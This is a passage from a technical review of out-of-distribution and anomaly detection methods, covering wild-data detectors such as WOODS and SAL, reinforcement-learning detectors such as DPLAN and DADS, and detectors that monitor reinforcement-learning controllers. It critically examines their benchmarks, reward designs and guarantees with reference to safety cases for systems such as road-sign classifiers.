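Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover an ideal filter instead of this step-by-step one. The ideal filter keeps exactly as many images as there are ID images in the wild data, a number no developer would know. Among all subsets of that size, it keeps the one whose median gradient lies closest to the reference.

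The theorems assume that the gradients are independent and that extreme values are as rare as under a bell curve. They also require the average OOD gradient to be far from the reference. The bound on missed OOD images further requires π to be at most 50%. For 95% confidence, this bound requires at least 738 wild images when π is 10%, and about 7.4 million when π is 0.1%.

Even with unlimited data and perfectly separated gradients, the limits are loose:

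| OOD share π | ID images wrongly removed, at most | OOD images left behind, at most | OOD images left behind by random removal, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | no limit | 90% |
| 40% | 67% | 75% | 60% |
| 50% | no limit | 50% | 50% |

The last column describes a filter that removes images at random, stopping when it has removed as many as there are OOD images. On average, it does no worse than the theorem's limit. The limit on wrongly removed ID images follows from counting alone, because a filter that removes only that many images can't remove more ID images than that. The theorems therefore don't show that medians help, and the case for Medix rests on its experiments.

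### What the experiments measured

The three papers use the same test set-up, with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 or 100 classes) as the ID data. Half of the 50,000 training images keep their labels. The other half are stripped of labels and mixed with images from one of five OOD sources to form the wild data. The sources are house numbers, textures, one scene collection and two versions of another. The test uses further images from the same OOD source. In these papers, FPR95 is the share of OOD images missed when the false alarm rate is 5%.

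The table gives the average over the five sources, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data. Outlier Exposure, a 2018 method that trains a classifier to make low-confidence predictions on known outliers, used the same mixed data as the other methods.

| Method | OOD images missed, π = 10% | OOD images missed, π = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 18.9% | 14.3% |
| WOODS | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| SAL | 1.9% | 1.4% |
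| Medix | – | 5.0% |

The best of ten detectors trained on ID data alone missed 42.8% of OOD inputs. Wild data clearly helped when they contained the OOD source used in the test. The WOODS figure for π = 10% comes from a variant that uses a separate small scoring network. WOODS missed 11.5% with the energy score described above.

WOODS led this benchmark when it appeared in 2022, as did SAL in 2024. Medix is newer, but the table contains no evidence that it improved on SAL. Abbas and colleagues omit SAL from their main Medix results, although their WOODS figures are identical to those in the table where Du and colleagues report SAL at π = 50%. They also report an average of 5.4% for Medix, but their five individual figures average 5.0%.

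Developers will probably get worse results than these, partly because of how the researchers chose their settings. Katz-Samuels and colleagues tuned WOODS with known OOD images from the source used in the test, and Abbas and colleagues picked k and the stopping point to maximise OOD performance. A developer with only unlabelled recordings can't do either. They could instead choose the settings that accept the fewest wild inputs at a fixed false alarm rate, as Katz-Samuels and colleagues describe, but the guarantee for this method also weakens in proportion to 1/π.

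OOD images that resemble the ID data were harder to detect even when the wild data contained such images. With half the classes of CIFAR-100 as ID and the other half as OOD, SAL missed 29.7% of the OOD images and WOODS 41.3%.

These wild sets are all artificial mixtures of existing datasets. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) applies WOODS to a more practical task, recognising plant diseases, but it also builds its wild set by mixing held-out plant images with unrelated photographs from ImageNet-O. A real fleet's recordings would contain many kinds of OOD input at once, in proportions that change from month to month.

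### When future OOD inputs differ from the wild ones

Katz-Samuels and colleagues also tested WOODS on OOD sources absent from the wild data. They used a large set of random internet images as the wild OOD data, again with π = 10%. The detector missed 71.7% of house numbers, compared with 0.5% when house numbers were in the wild data. An energy score trained on ID data alone missed 85.8%, so the random images helped a little.

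Even when every image in the wild set was OOD, WOODS missed 62.1% of the house numbers, so more of the same wild data would not have closed the gap. The variety of the random images was part of the difficulty, since the detector trained at π = 10% also missed 55.5% of new images from that same set.

SAL's performance fell less in a similar test on CIFAR-10, an easier ID dataset. Its average miss rate rose from 0.7% to 7.5% when the wild OOD images were random. On CIFAR-100, performance fell further after a smaller change. Du and colleagues put cropped versions of photographs into the wild data and tested on resized versions from the same collection, and SAL missed 43.1% of them.

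For the road sign detector, a detection rate measured on last year's recordings therefore covers the kinds of OOD input in those recordings. It is weak evidence of how well the detector will flag a new type of roadworks sign, and perhaps even familiar graffiti seen through a new camera, because a change in image processing alone can make what the detector learned ineffective.

### Ten thousand frames

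How rare OOD inputs are matters as much as what kind they are. Suppose the car records 10,000 wild frames, and a filter like SAL's keeps every OOD frame (a generous assumption) but also wrongly keeps 5% of the ID frames as candidate outliers.

| | π = 10% | π = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| OOD frames recorded | 1,000 | 10 |
| ID frames recorded | 9,000 | 9,990 |
| ID frames wrongly kept | 450 | about 500 |
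| Candidate outliers in total | 1,450 | about 510 |
| OOD share of the candidates | 69% | 2% |

The final classifier learns mostly from real OOD frames in the first case, but 98% of its "OOD" examples in the second are ordinary frames. Recording more frames would not change these percentages. For half of the candidates to be OOD at π = 0.1%, the filter could keep at most one ordinary frame in a thousand.

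The experiments suggest that the final classifier can tolerate many ID images among the filter's OOD candidates. On CIFAR-100 with textures as the OOD source and π = 10%, SAL's filter wrongly selected 3.7% of ID images and missed 30% of OOD images, so about two thirds of its candidates were really OOD. At π = 5%, only about half were, yet the finished detector missed 5.8% of OOD textures, almost the same as the 5.7% at π = 10%. But 5% was the lowest π that either Du and colleagues or Katz-Samuels and colleagues tested, and it is 50 times the value in the second column.

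The wrongly kept frames also introduce a bias, because they are the ordinary frames with the highest scores. These tend to be the frames the classifier is least sure about, probably including rare European signs. Training on them as outliers could teach the detector to flag legitimate but unusual signs. WOODS avoids this bias because it doesn't select frames, but it then has to learn from a difference of ten frames in 10,000. Medix would do worse than SAL here. The smallest k that Abbas and colleagues considered was 4,000, so a single round would remove at least 3,990 ordinary frames.

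At this scale, the easiest remedy is manual review. Someone could look through 510 candidates in an afternoon and find the ten OOD frames. The developer would then have a few labelled anomalies, which call for a different kind of training.

### What still has to be clean

A detector trained only on ID data needs those data to be free of OOD inputs. Outlier Exposure also needs a set of outliers with no ID images in it, and Katz-Samuels and colleagues point out how much labour it takes to remove them. Methods that use wild data do not need a clean outlier set, but their ID data must still be free of OOD inputs. WOODS measures its false alarms on the labelled ID images, and SAL computes both its reference gradient and its threshold from them. If those images include mislabelled foreign signs, the detector learns to accept such signs, even if the wild data contain many of them.

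The ordinary part of the wild data must also match the labelled images. If the labelled photographs all show dry weather and the fleet drives through rain, the rainy frames differ from the ID data just as foreign signs do, so the detector will learn to flag rain. Flagging rain may be right until the developer retrains the classifier, but the car is supposed to work in rain, and each alarm takes it out of service. An earlier proof showed that, without labels, no method can reliably tell a drift in ordinary inputs from the arrival of new kinds of input.

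The evidence is also weak because consecutive frames are not independent. At ten frames a second, 10,000 frames cover less than 17 minutes of driving, and the ten OOD frames in the second column could all show one sign that was in view for one second. A safety case should therefore count separate encounters, places and days, because counting frames greatly overstates the evidence.

### Who bears the risk during collection

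A deployed classifier gathers wild data as it works, so Katz-Samuels and colleagues describe the data as almost free. This is true of the labelling cost, but each OOD frame marks a moment when the classifier gave an answer about something it had never learned, before there was a detector that might have caught the error. Du and colleagues name autonomous driving and healthcare as fields with abundant wild data, and such errors can injure people in both.

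If the developer wants 1,000 separate encounters with OOD signs, each in view for three seconds, and π is 0.1%, the fleet has to drive for about 830 hours. That is little for a large fleet, but a wrong answer in any of these encounters could affect the passengers and the people nearby. Those present in the first months bear the extra risk, including pedestrians who did not choose to use the system, while most of the benefit goes to people who travel later.

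During this period, a human can do most of the driving while the sign detector runs in the background and its outputs are only recorded. This reduces the risk to roughly that of ordinary driving, and the camera still captures much the same signs. The approach works less well for a reinforcement learning agent, because the agent's actions determine which states it reaches. A human operator would avoid many of the situations the agent would steer into, so the recordings would lack the inputs its detector needs.

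If the system has to act on its own while it collects data, the safety case for that period has to rely on existing protections, such as a narrower operational design domain or a detector trained on ID data alone, because the detector that will be trained on the collected data does not exist yet. A narrower domain also limits what the wild data covers. A fleet confined to dry motorways will not record the rain and village signs it will meet once the developer lifts the restriction.

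## A detector trained by reward on a few labelled anomalies

A developer who reviews suspicious recordings by hand ends up with a few labelled anomalies and a large unlabelled set. *Toward Deep Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Pang and Shen, 2021) presents a detector for this situation, DPLAN (Deep Q-learning with Partially Labeled Anomalies). It is designed for tables of data, such as records of network traffic, in which each row is one input. It is meant to learn from the labelled anomalies and also find kinds of anomaly that nobody has labelled. DPLAN is a reinforcement learning agent whose only task is to flag rows.

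### One step of training

The agent's state is a single row, which it either flags as anomalous or passes as normal. It then receives a reward and a new row. With probability one half, the new row is a labelled anomaly chosen at random. Otherwise, the program draws 1,000 unlabelled rows. If the agent flagged the last row, the program picks the row closest to it, because anomalies may lie close together. If the agent passed the last row, the program picks the row farthest from it, because a row very unlike an ordinary one may be anomalous. The program measures these distances in the last hidden layer of the agent's neural network, which describes each row with 20 numbers.

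The reward is the sum of an external and an intrinsic part. The external reward depends on the labels:

- +1 for flagging a labelled anomaly
- 0 for passing an unlabelled row
- −1 for passing a labelled anomaly or flagging an unlabelled row

The intrinsic reward is a score between 0 and 1 from an isolation forest, a detector that needs no labels. The forest makes random cuts through the data, and rows that end up alone after few cuts get high scores. Pang and Shen added it to encourage the agent to explore unusual unlabelled rows. The table gives the total reward for three rows with assumed forest scores.

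| Row | Forest score | Reward for flagging | Reward for passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled anomaly | 0.7 | 1 + 0.7 = 1.7 | −1 + 0.7 = −0.3 |
| Ordinary unlabelled row | 0.2 | −1 + 0.2 = −0.8 | 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Rare unlabelled row | 0.9 | −1 + 0.9 = −0.1 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 |

The intrinsic reward adds the same amount whether the agent flags a row or passes it, so it can't change which action earns more reward at that step. Flagging earns 2 more than passing for a labelled anomaly and 1 less for any unlabelled row, however rare. The rare row in the table may be a real anomaly, but the agent gets more reward for passing it.

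The intrinsic reward still affects the detector's output because DPLAN's anomaly score is the agent's learned value for flagging a row, whichever action the agent prefers. In the column for flagging, the labelled anomaly has the highest value, followed by the rare row and then the ordinary one. Pang and Shen justify the score by this ordering, which depends on the forest giving anomalies higher scores than normal rows.

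The learned value is called a Q-value. Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards, with rewards shrinking by a factor γ = 0.99 for each step of delay. A neural network, the deep Q-network, estimates it. DPLAN stores its past steps, repeatedly draws 32 of them at random, and adjusts the network to bring Q(s, a) closer to

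r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next row, and the maximum is over the two actions a′. Q̂ is an older copy of the network, which keeps the target from shifting at every step.

### What reinforcement learning adds

In DPLAN, the agent's action affects only which row comes next, and only half the time, whereas in most reinforcement learning problems it changes the agent's surroundings. If the agent ignored future rewards, it would be learning an ordinary classification task, separating labelled anomalies from unlabelled rows. It would flag a row if more than a third of similar rows in its training stream were labelled anomalies, because a correct flag gains 2 and a wrong one loses 1.

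Even counting future rewards, an agent that maximised its reward exactly would still pass every unlabelled row that it could tell apart from the labelled anomalies. Flagging an unlabelled row lowers the reward by 1 immediately. It may lead to rows with higher intrinsic rewards, but each of those rewards can be at most 1 higher, and the chain of unlabelled rows continues with probability one half at each step. With the discount, the future gain is at most 0.495 + 0.495² + 0.495³ + …, or about 0.98, which is just under the immediate loss.

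The default settings also give the agent little chance to learn to account for future reward. Training lasts 20,000 steps, with a warm-up of 10,000 steps in which the agent only gathers experience. The older copy Q̂ changes every 10,000 steps. The estimate of future reward therefore comes from an untrained network for at least half of the learning.

What remains is mainly a rule for choosing training examples. Pang and Shen tested how much this rule matters by removing parts of DPLAN. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve (AUC-PR), which is the average precision over all detection rates. Precision is the share of flagged rows that are anomalous. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores the share of anomalies in the test data. The table shows their average results for seven datasets on network intrusion and, separately, for six on other subjects.

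| Version | Seven intrusion datasets | Six other datasets | All 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DPLAN | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| External reward only | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| External reward only, rows drawn at random | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.47 |

Removing the intrinsic reward made almost no difference (0.690 against 0.686 before rounding). Random sampling greatly reduced performance on the six other datasets but not on the intrusion data. It removed both the choice of neighbours and the balance between labelled and unlabelled rows. Labelled anomalies made up at most about 1% of the training data, so an agent that drew rows at random rarely saw one. A version that kept the balance but ignored the agent's actions would have isolated the contribution of reinforcement learning, but Pang and Shen don't report one.

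Comparing DPLAN with detectors that don't use reinforcement learning gives some indirect evidence. DevNet trains a network to give labelled anomalies scores far above a reference bell curve. Deep SAD learns a representation that places ordinary rows close to a central point and labelled anomalies far from it. Both were also trained on balanced batches. DPLAN averaged an AUC-PR of 0.690 over the 13 datasets, against 0.641 for DevNet and 0.621 for Deep SAD, and the version without intrinsic reward also scored higher than both. Something other than balance therefore helped, perhaps the choice of neighbours or the different loss function. Pang and Shen describe DPLAN's gains as 7% and 11%, which are relative figures equivalent to absolute gains of 0.05 and 0.07.

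They also tried a simpler way to use the forest, adding its most suspicious unlabelled rows to DevNet's training set as if they were labelled anomalies. This lowered DevNet's average from 0.641 to 0.613.

### Known and unknown anomalies in 48 datasets

Pang and Shen evaluated DPLAN on 48 datasets from only four sources: network intrusion, thyroid disease, human activity recorded by a phone, and forest cover. They made 13 datasets by labelling 60 anomalies from a single class. They made the other 35 by adding labelled classes, one at a time, to the seven of those 13 that cover network intrusion. Network intrusion therefore accounts for 42 of the 48 datasets.

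DPLAN did considerably better on the intrusion data when more attack classes were labelled. Its AUC-PR ranged from 0.438 to 0.768 with one labelled class, and from 0.826 to 0.853 with six of the seven labelled. When only "reconnaissance" attacks were labelled, a detector that used no labels did slightly better than DPLAN (0.457 against 0.438).

The "unknown" classes in these tests had no labels, but the unlabelled training data included examples of them. The tests therefore provide no evidence of how well the detector finds anomalies that were absent from the training data, such as a road sign that doesn't exist yet.

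The published scores also pool known and unknown classes. Because pooled AUROC is an average over all the anomalies in the test, it still gives a minimum AUROC for the unknown classes, calculated by assuming that the detector ranked every known anomaly above every normal row.

| Labelled class | Share of test anomalies from unknown classes | Pooled AUROC | AUROC on unknown classes, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
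| Walking upstairs (phone) | 50% | 0.996 | 0.99 |
| Cottonwood (forest cover) | 86% | 0.923 | 0.91 |
| Exploits (intrusion) | 85% | 0.906 | 0.88 |
| Reconnaissance (intrusion) | 85% | 0.809 | 0.77 |
| Subnormal (thyroid) | 31% | 0.821 | 0.42 |

DPLAN clearly detected some unlabelled classes, perhaps because they resemble labelled ones, as walking downstairs resembles walking upstairs in phone data. But the published figure in the last row is compatible with DPLAN having done worse than chance on the unknown class.

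### DADS and a second test of DPLAN

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran DPLAN themselves in *Deep Anomaly Detection and Search via Reinforcement Learning* and got much worse results than Pang and Shen. In all four of their settings, DPLAN's average AUROC was below that of a plain isolation forest. In the setting with unknown classes and 10% anomalies in the unlabelled data, DPLAN averaged 0.671, compared with 0.798 for the isolation forest, 0.813 for Deep SAD and 0.839 for DevNet. On the phone data with "walking upstairs" labelled, they measured 0.628 for DPLAN, while Pang and Shen had reported 0.996.

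Chen and colleagues did not replicate the original tests exactly. They picked neighbours from 100 rows instead of 1,000 to save time, and their unlabelled data contained more anomalies than the 2% in Pang and Shen's main tests. But if changes like these can turn an almost perfect detector into a poor one, a safety argument can't rely on the original figures.

The paper's own detector, DADS, searches through three pools of data instead of choosing neighbours. The agent scores each row from 0 to 1 and flags it if the score is at least 0.1. A flagged unlabelled row moves to a temporary pool. If the agent keeps flagging it there, the row moves to the anomaly pool and counts as a known anomaly for the rest of the training episode. The number of flags required starts at about eight and changes during training.

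DADS gives the agent a reward of +1 for flagging a row in the anomaly pool and −1 for passing it. In the temporary pool, the flag that promotes a row out of the pool earns +1, and all other actions earn 0. For a row in the unlabelled pool, the reward is the row's isolation forest score, whatever the agent does.

None of these rewards directly penalises a false alarm, so an agent that flagged every row would collect every +1 and never receive a −1. To guard against this, Chen and colleagues make promotion harder when it becomes too frequent, and they use a labelled validation set to choose how long to train. That set contains a fifth of all the data, and a developer with only a few labelled anomalies would not have a labelled set that large.

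In the setting where DPLAN averaged 0.671, DADS averaged 0.889. XGBoost, an ordinary supervised classifier, did better with 0.906, because of a large lead on the thyroid data. The search contributed little to DADS, since removing it lowered the average over different levels of contamination only from 0.896 to 0.880. With labels for 1% of the known thyroid anomalies, the search reduced AUROC from 0.758 to 0.663. Wrong promotions may explain this drop, because the agent then earns reward for repeating its own mistake.

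### Rewards for time series and brain scans

In *DRTA* (Golchin, Rekabdar and Liu, 2025), the agent receives a sliding window of measurements and labels the latest one as normal or anomalous. The reward is +5 for a correct alarm, +1 for correctly labelling a point normal, −1 for a false alarm and −5 for a miss. Under these rewards, raising an alarm has the higher expected reward when the probability of an anomaly exceeds one in six.

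DRTA adds a bonus, λ times the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal windows and does worse on unusual ones. Like DPLAN's intrinsic reward, this bonus is the same for both actions. After each episode, the program updates the weight λ within fixed limits:

new λ = λ + α (target reward − episode reward)

The constant α sets the size of the adjustment. The idea is to rely on the autoencoder while the agent classifies badly and on the labels once it improves. However, the episode reward includes the bonus, so a series with many unusual windows can lower λ even if the agent still classifies badly.

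In DRTA, a person labels the points the agent is least certain about. On Yahoo A1, a web-traffic benchmark, DRTA's detection rate fell from 90% to 50% as the labelled share rose from 1% to 10%, and its F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, fell from 0.90 to 0.67. Over the same range, the F1 of an earlier detector with a fixed weight rose from 0.83 to 0.92. DRTA's detection rates are all multiples of 10%, which suggests that the test contained few anomalies, so chance may explain part of the decline.

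A follow-up, *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Golchin, Rekabdar and Justo, 2026), keeps these rewards and uses a language model to rate how anomalous each window looks, from 0 to 1. The program then adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward, where φ(s) is the rating of window s, s′ is the next window, and γ is the discount factor. This potential-based reward shaping leaves the best policy unchanged because the added terms cancel along an episode, except at its start and end.

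The guarantee holds but gives little assurance here. The next window arrives whatever the agent does, so the added term is the same for both actions. It can affect how training proceeds, but it carries no information about which action is right. In theory, the best policy is the same with any language model. In the experiments on Yahoo A1, F1 was 0.74 with Llama-3.2-3B, 0.56 with Phi-2 and 0.14 with GPT-3.5. These models are all much weaker than current ones. With GPT-3.5, about 93% of alarms were false. Golchin and colleagues report no run without a language model, so their results don't show whether the ratings help.

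*Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Brain MRI Using a Domain-Agnostic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Mohsenzadeh, 2025) drops the intrinsic reward. Its agent classifies small patches of a brain scan, with neighbours chosen in a similar way to DPLAN. The agent earns +1 for flagging a tumour patch and 0 for passing a healthy one, and it loses 1 for a miss and 2 for a false alarm. Flagging therefore has the higher expected reward only when a tumour is more likely than not. The heavier penalty for false alarms was deliberate, but a hospital using the detector for screening might well want to penalise misses more heavily.

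With ten labelled tumour images, the detector's AUROC was 0.887 for whole images and 0.967 for individual pixels (the paper's abstract swaps these figures). Performance then levelled off, and 300 labelled images raised the whole-image figure only to 0.899. Both the labelled and the test anomalies were glioblastomas, a type of brain tumour, so the results don't show whether the detector would detect other diseases.

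Zhang and Mohsenzadeh compared reinforcement learning with ordinary classifiers that used the same features, on photographs of industrial defects. Their detector reached a pixel AUROC of 0.993, while a standard classifier reached 0.317. The classifier's score is far below chance (0.5), which means it usually ranked defective pixels below normal ones, and reversing its scores would have given 0.683. That suggests a fault in the baseline, so the comparison is weak evidence for reinforcement learning.

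| Detector | Labels | Reward terms | Test data | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPLAN | 60 anomalies per known class | +1, 0 or −1, plus forest score | 48 datasets from four sources | None on detection |
| DADS | 1–50% of known anomalies, plus a labelled validation set | +1 or −1 for the anomaly pool, +1 for a promotion, forest score for unlabelled rows | Eight tabular datasets | None |
| DRTA | 1–10% of points | +5, +1, −1 or −5, plus weighted reconstruction error | Yahoo A1 and A2 | None |
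| Brain scan detector | 1–300 images with marked tumours, plus healthy scans | +1, 0, −1 or −2 | 1,000 patients' scans, two industrial datasets | An argument that training converges |
| Language model shaping | Points the agent is unsure about | DRTA's terms, plus the change in the model's rating | Yahoo A1 and server data | Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged |

The two guarantees concern training. Neither of them bounds the share of anomalies that the finished detector misses.

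### Blind spots inherited from the isolation forest

A reward based on another detector's score can pass on that detector's mistakes. To build one tree, an isolation forest takes a random sample of rows, picks a measurement at random and cuts the data at a random value of it. It repeats this on each side until every row is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. The score of a row x is

s(x) = 2^(−E(h)/c)

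where E(h) is the average number of cuts before the row is alone, and c is a normalising constant that depends on the sample size. With 256 rows per tree, c is about 10.2. A row that is alone after four cuts scores 0.76, and one that takes twelve scores 0.44.

Each cut uses only one measurement, so the forest can miss unusual combinations of ordinary values. *Extended Isolation Forest* (Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner, 2018) demonstrated this with two clusters of points, centred at (0, 10) and (10, 0). Cuts concentrate around both clusters and extend across the whole plane, so they also cross at (0, 0) and (10, 10), where there are no data. The forest gives these "ghost" regions low anomaly scores, as if they held normal points.

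In a cold store, the compressor might work hard whenever the door is open and idle when it is shut. An idle compressor with the door open would be a fault, even though each reading is common on its own. If the forest scores this combination 0.3 instead of 0.9, DPLAN's immediate reward for flagging it falls from −0.1 to −0.7, close to the −0.8 for an ordinary row, and the fault ranks among normal readings.

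DPLAN applies its forest to the 20 numbers from the agent's network instead of the raw measurements, so the anomalies it misses depend on what the network has learned and are harder for an engineer to predict. The network may also discard information that would reveal a new kind of anomaly, much as the classifier of aeroplanes, cats and trucks failed to separate dogs from cats. This probably does limited harm in DPLAN, because the intrinsic reward hardly affected the results. DADS depends more on the forest, which supplies all the reward for rows in the unlabelled pool and helps choose them. Two other detectors and a random option also help choose the rows, which should expose the agent to some anomalies that the forest misses.

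Better forests reduce the problem. Hariri and colleagues make cuts at random angles, which, according to *Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (2026), separates points near slanted boundaries more efficiently. Straight cuts at any angle still have trouble with an anomaly surrounded by a ring of normal points. *Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2022) therefore passes the data through untrained random networks before cutting, which in effect makes curved cuts in the original data. A developer could use either forest in the reward, but would have to test the resulting detector again because it would miss different anomalies.

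### A bias towards known anomalies

DPLAN's external reward treats every unlabelled row as normal. If the unlabelled data contains a new kind of attack, the agent loses 1 each time it flags that attack. The intrinsic reward reduces the effect on the score but doesn't remove the penalty. The labels can teach the detector to recognise known anomalies and ignore others.

Ye, Chen and Zheng measured this kind of bias without reinforcement learning in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2021). They compared Deep SAD with Deep SVDD, a similar detector that trains on normal data alone, and set both thresholds for the same false alarm rate. In data on misuse of radio frequencies, labelling one type of misuse raised the detection rate for that type and a similar one from almost zero to over 93%. The detection rate for two dissimilar types dropped by more than 50%.

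The harm depended on which anomalies had labels. When tops were the normal class in a set of clothing images, labelled shirts improved detection of pullovers but worsened detection of some classes that look less like shirts. Labelled trainers, which look nothing like tops, improved detection of trainers, sandals, boots and bags and left the other classes about the same. Ye and colleagues explain that anomalies close to the normal data force larger changes in the score. This is awkward for safety work because developers often most want labels for anomalies that resemble normal inputs.

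*Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) describes a similar failure in an image classifier. The classifier's AUROC was 0.98 when trained on normal images and unrelated outliers, but 0.75 when trained on a limited selection of the real anomalies.

An average over all anomalies can hide such a loss. To check for one in the road sign detector, the developer could leave one labelled type, such as graffiti, out of the training data, retrain the detector and measure how much of the graffiti it flags at a fixed false alarm rate. Repeating this for each type, and comparing the results with those of a detector trained without anomaly labels, would show where training on the other labels makes detection worse. This test would not cover types that nobody has collected.

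Setting the threshold also requires clean data, even though training DPLAN does not. If 2% of the unlabelled rows are anomalies and a developer sets the threshold to flag the top 1%, the detector will miss at least half of those anomalies, even if it ranks all of them above every normal row.

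## Detectors that watch reinforcement learning agents

DPLAN is a detector trained by reinforcement learning. Other detectors monitor a controller trained that way, checking its states or transitions for signs that conditions have changed. Early ones measured the controller's uncertainty. Most later ones predict the effects of the controller's actions or look for unusual patterns in its recent readings. Benchmarks published in 2026 showed that a common way of testing these detectors can make them look much better than they are.

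### An agent's actions determine its next inputs

A reinforcement learning agent's actions affect its later inputs, whereas a road sign classifier's answer doesn't change which sign comes next. When an agent drives a delivery vehicle, for example, the wheel speeds determine where the vehicle will be a moment later and what its range sensors will measure there. If one wheel sticks, the vehicle veers off course and reaches places it rarely visited in training. The agent chooses its next actions from there, so a fault that lasts one second can affect every later input.

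The 500 steps of one run, like consecutive camera frames, are not independent samples, and all runs of one controller share its patterns of behavior. A detector's scores also change during a run even when there is no fault, because starting out and approaching the goal are different situations.

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink et al., 2024) distinguishes two kinds of anomaly. Sensory anomalies change the agent's observations but not the environment's dynamics, meaning the probability P(s′|s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. Semantic anomalies change the dynamics. For images, "semantic" refers to new categories, so "sensor faults" and "changed dynamics" are clearer names.

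A range sensor that reports two metres when the obstacle is one metre away is faulty, while worn tyres change the vehicle's dynamics. The two kinds of problem are harder to tell apart once the vehicle is moving, because a controller that acts on a wrong reading also sends the vehicle along the wrong path. They still need different responses, since switching to a second sensor can correct for a faulty one but doesn't help with worn tyres.

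### Early detectors based on uncertainty

*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent trained to cross a small grid from left to right. Its neural network had ten output heads, each trained on a different random part of the data to estimate the value of every action. Disagreement between the heads measures epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data would reduce. When the agent had to cross from right to left, the heads disagreed more than in the original task at every stage of training. Dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a network, did not separate the two tasks reliably. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) also found that ensembles, groups of separately trained models, performed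 best.

Disagreement among the heads can miss a change in dynamics because it depends on the state and the action but not on what happens next. When a vehicle with worn tyres is in a familiar state and takes a familiar action, the heads will agree even though the result will be unusual. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, addressed this by predicting future observations and monitoring the prediction error.

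### PEDM: predicting the result of each action

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, added the agent's actions to the prediction. Their detector is called PEDM, for Probabilistic Ensemble Dynamics Model, and works as follows:

1. Record 50 clean runs of the trained agent and set five aside.
2. Train five neural networks on random resamples of the other 45 runs. Given a state and an action, each network predicts a mean and a variance for every number in the next state.
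3. In operation, draw 200 possible next states from each network, making 1,000 predictions.
4. Observe the real next state and calculate its mean squared difference from each prediction. The smallest difference is the anomaly score.
5. Raise an alarm if the score reaches a threshold set from the five runs kept aside.

Suppose a pair of wheel speeds normally moves the vehicle about 0.50 metres, and the 1,000 predictions range from 0.47 to 0.53. If the vehicle moves 0.52 metres, some prediction will be almost exactly right, and the score will be close to zero. If worn tyres reduce the movement to 0.40 metres, even the best prediction is off by 0.07, giving a score of 0.0049. Taking the smallest error lets PEDM tolerate ordinary randomness, because only one prediction has to be close.

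Haider and colleagues tested PEDM on a simulated running robot, two robot arms and a cart that balances a pole. They changed the robots' mass, altered the agent's actions or applied an outside force. PEDM's AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.96 for severe changes. For minor changes, of about 1%, it was between 0.47 and 0.58, close to chance. Haider and colleagues consider these misses tolerable because the minor changes reduced the agents' reward by at most 1%. A safety case would need more evidence than that, because reward averages over many aims and can stay the same while a rare hazard becomes more likely.

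A much simpler detector, which measured the distance from each transition to the nearest transitions in the training data, came close to PEDM in some tests. It equalled PEDM's 0.93 on the running robot but reached only 0.65 on the pole-balancing cart, where PEDM reached 0.96. The cart's agent corrected most disturbances before they led to unusual states, but the direct results of its actions were still abnormal, and PEDM detected this.

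In the same experiments, Haider and colleagues also tested disagreement as a score. When they replaced the prediction error with the variance of the 1,000 predictions, AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.74. They suspect that the networks often make the same wrong prediction with high confidence.

Choosing the threshold was harder. When the threshold was the highest score in the clean validation runs, detection worked fairly well on three of the machines but poorly on the running robot. The robot's runs lasted 1,000 steps instead of 150 or 200, so its five validation runs contained more transitions and more extreme scores. Under this rule, collecting more clean data can raise the threshold but never lower it, so it tends to make the detector less sensitive.

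### DEXTER and DEEDEE: patterns over several steps

PEDM judges each transition separately. Dust on a camera lens can shift every reading slightly in the same direction, so that no single transition looks strange. To imitate such faults, Nasvytis and colleagues generated noise in which each value depends on the one before:

Yₜ = 0.95 Yₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here εₜ is fresh random noise. In a second version, each value depends on the one two steps earlier. They first trained agents with uncorrelated noise, then switched to correlated noise partway through a run, so the detector had to identify a change in the noise's pattern rather than the first appearance of noise.

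Their detector, DEXTER (Detection via Extraction of Time Series Representations), takes the last ten values of each number in the state. It calculates hundreds of statistics from them, such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. A separate isolation forest for each number then scores its statistics, and DEXTER averages the scores. The table gives average AUROC over the individual tests.

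| Change | Tests | PEDM | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated sensor noise | 18 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Correlated noise in the dynamics | 12 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Minor changes from the PEDM study | 10 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Severe changes from the PEDM study | 10 | 0.93 | 0.65 |

PEDM was clearly better on severe changes, and DEXTER was better on the other three kinds. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two. DEXTER examines each number separately, so it can miss unusual combinations of ordinary values, such as the cold store's compressor being idle while the door is open. Averaging can also hide a fault that affects only one of many sensors.

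Nasvytis and colleagues also made a version that accumulates evidence over time, DEXTER+C. It uses a cumulative sum (CUSUM), a method from 1954:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā)

Aₜ is the current anomaly score and Ā is its average in clean runs. Scores slightly above average add up until Sₜ crosses the threshold, while the effect of an isolated high score fades. The threshold is chosen to give a false alarm in 1% of clean runs, which is easier to use in a safety argument than a false-alarm rate per step.

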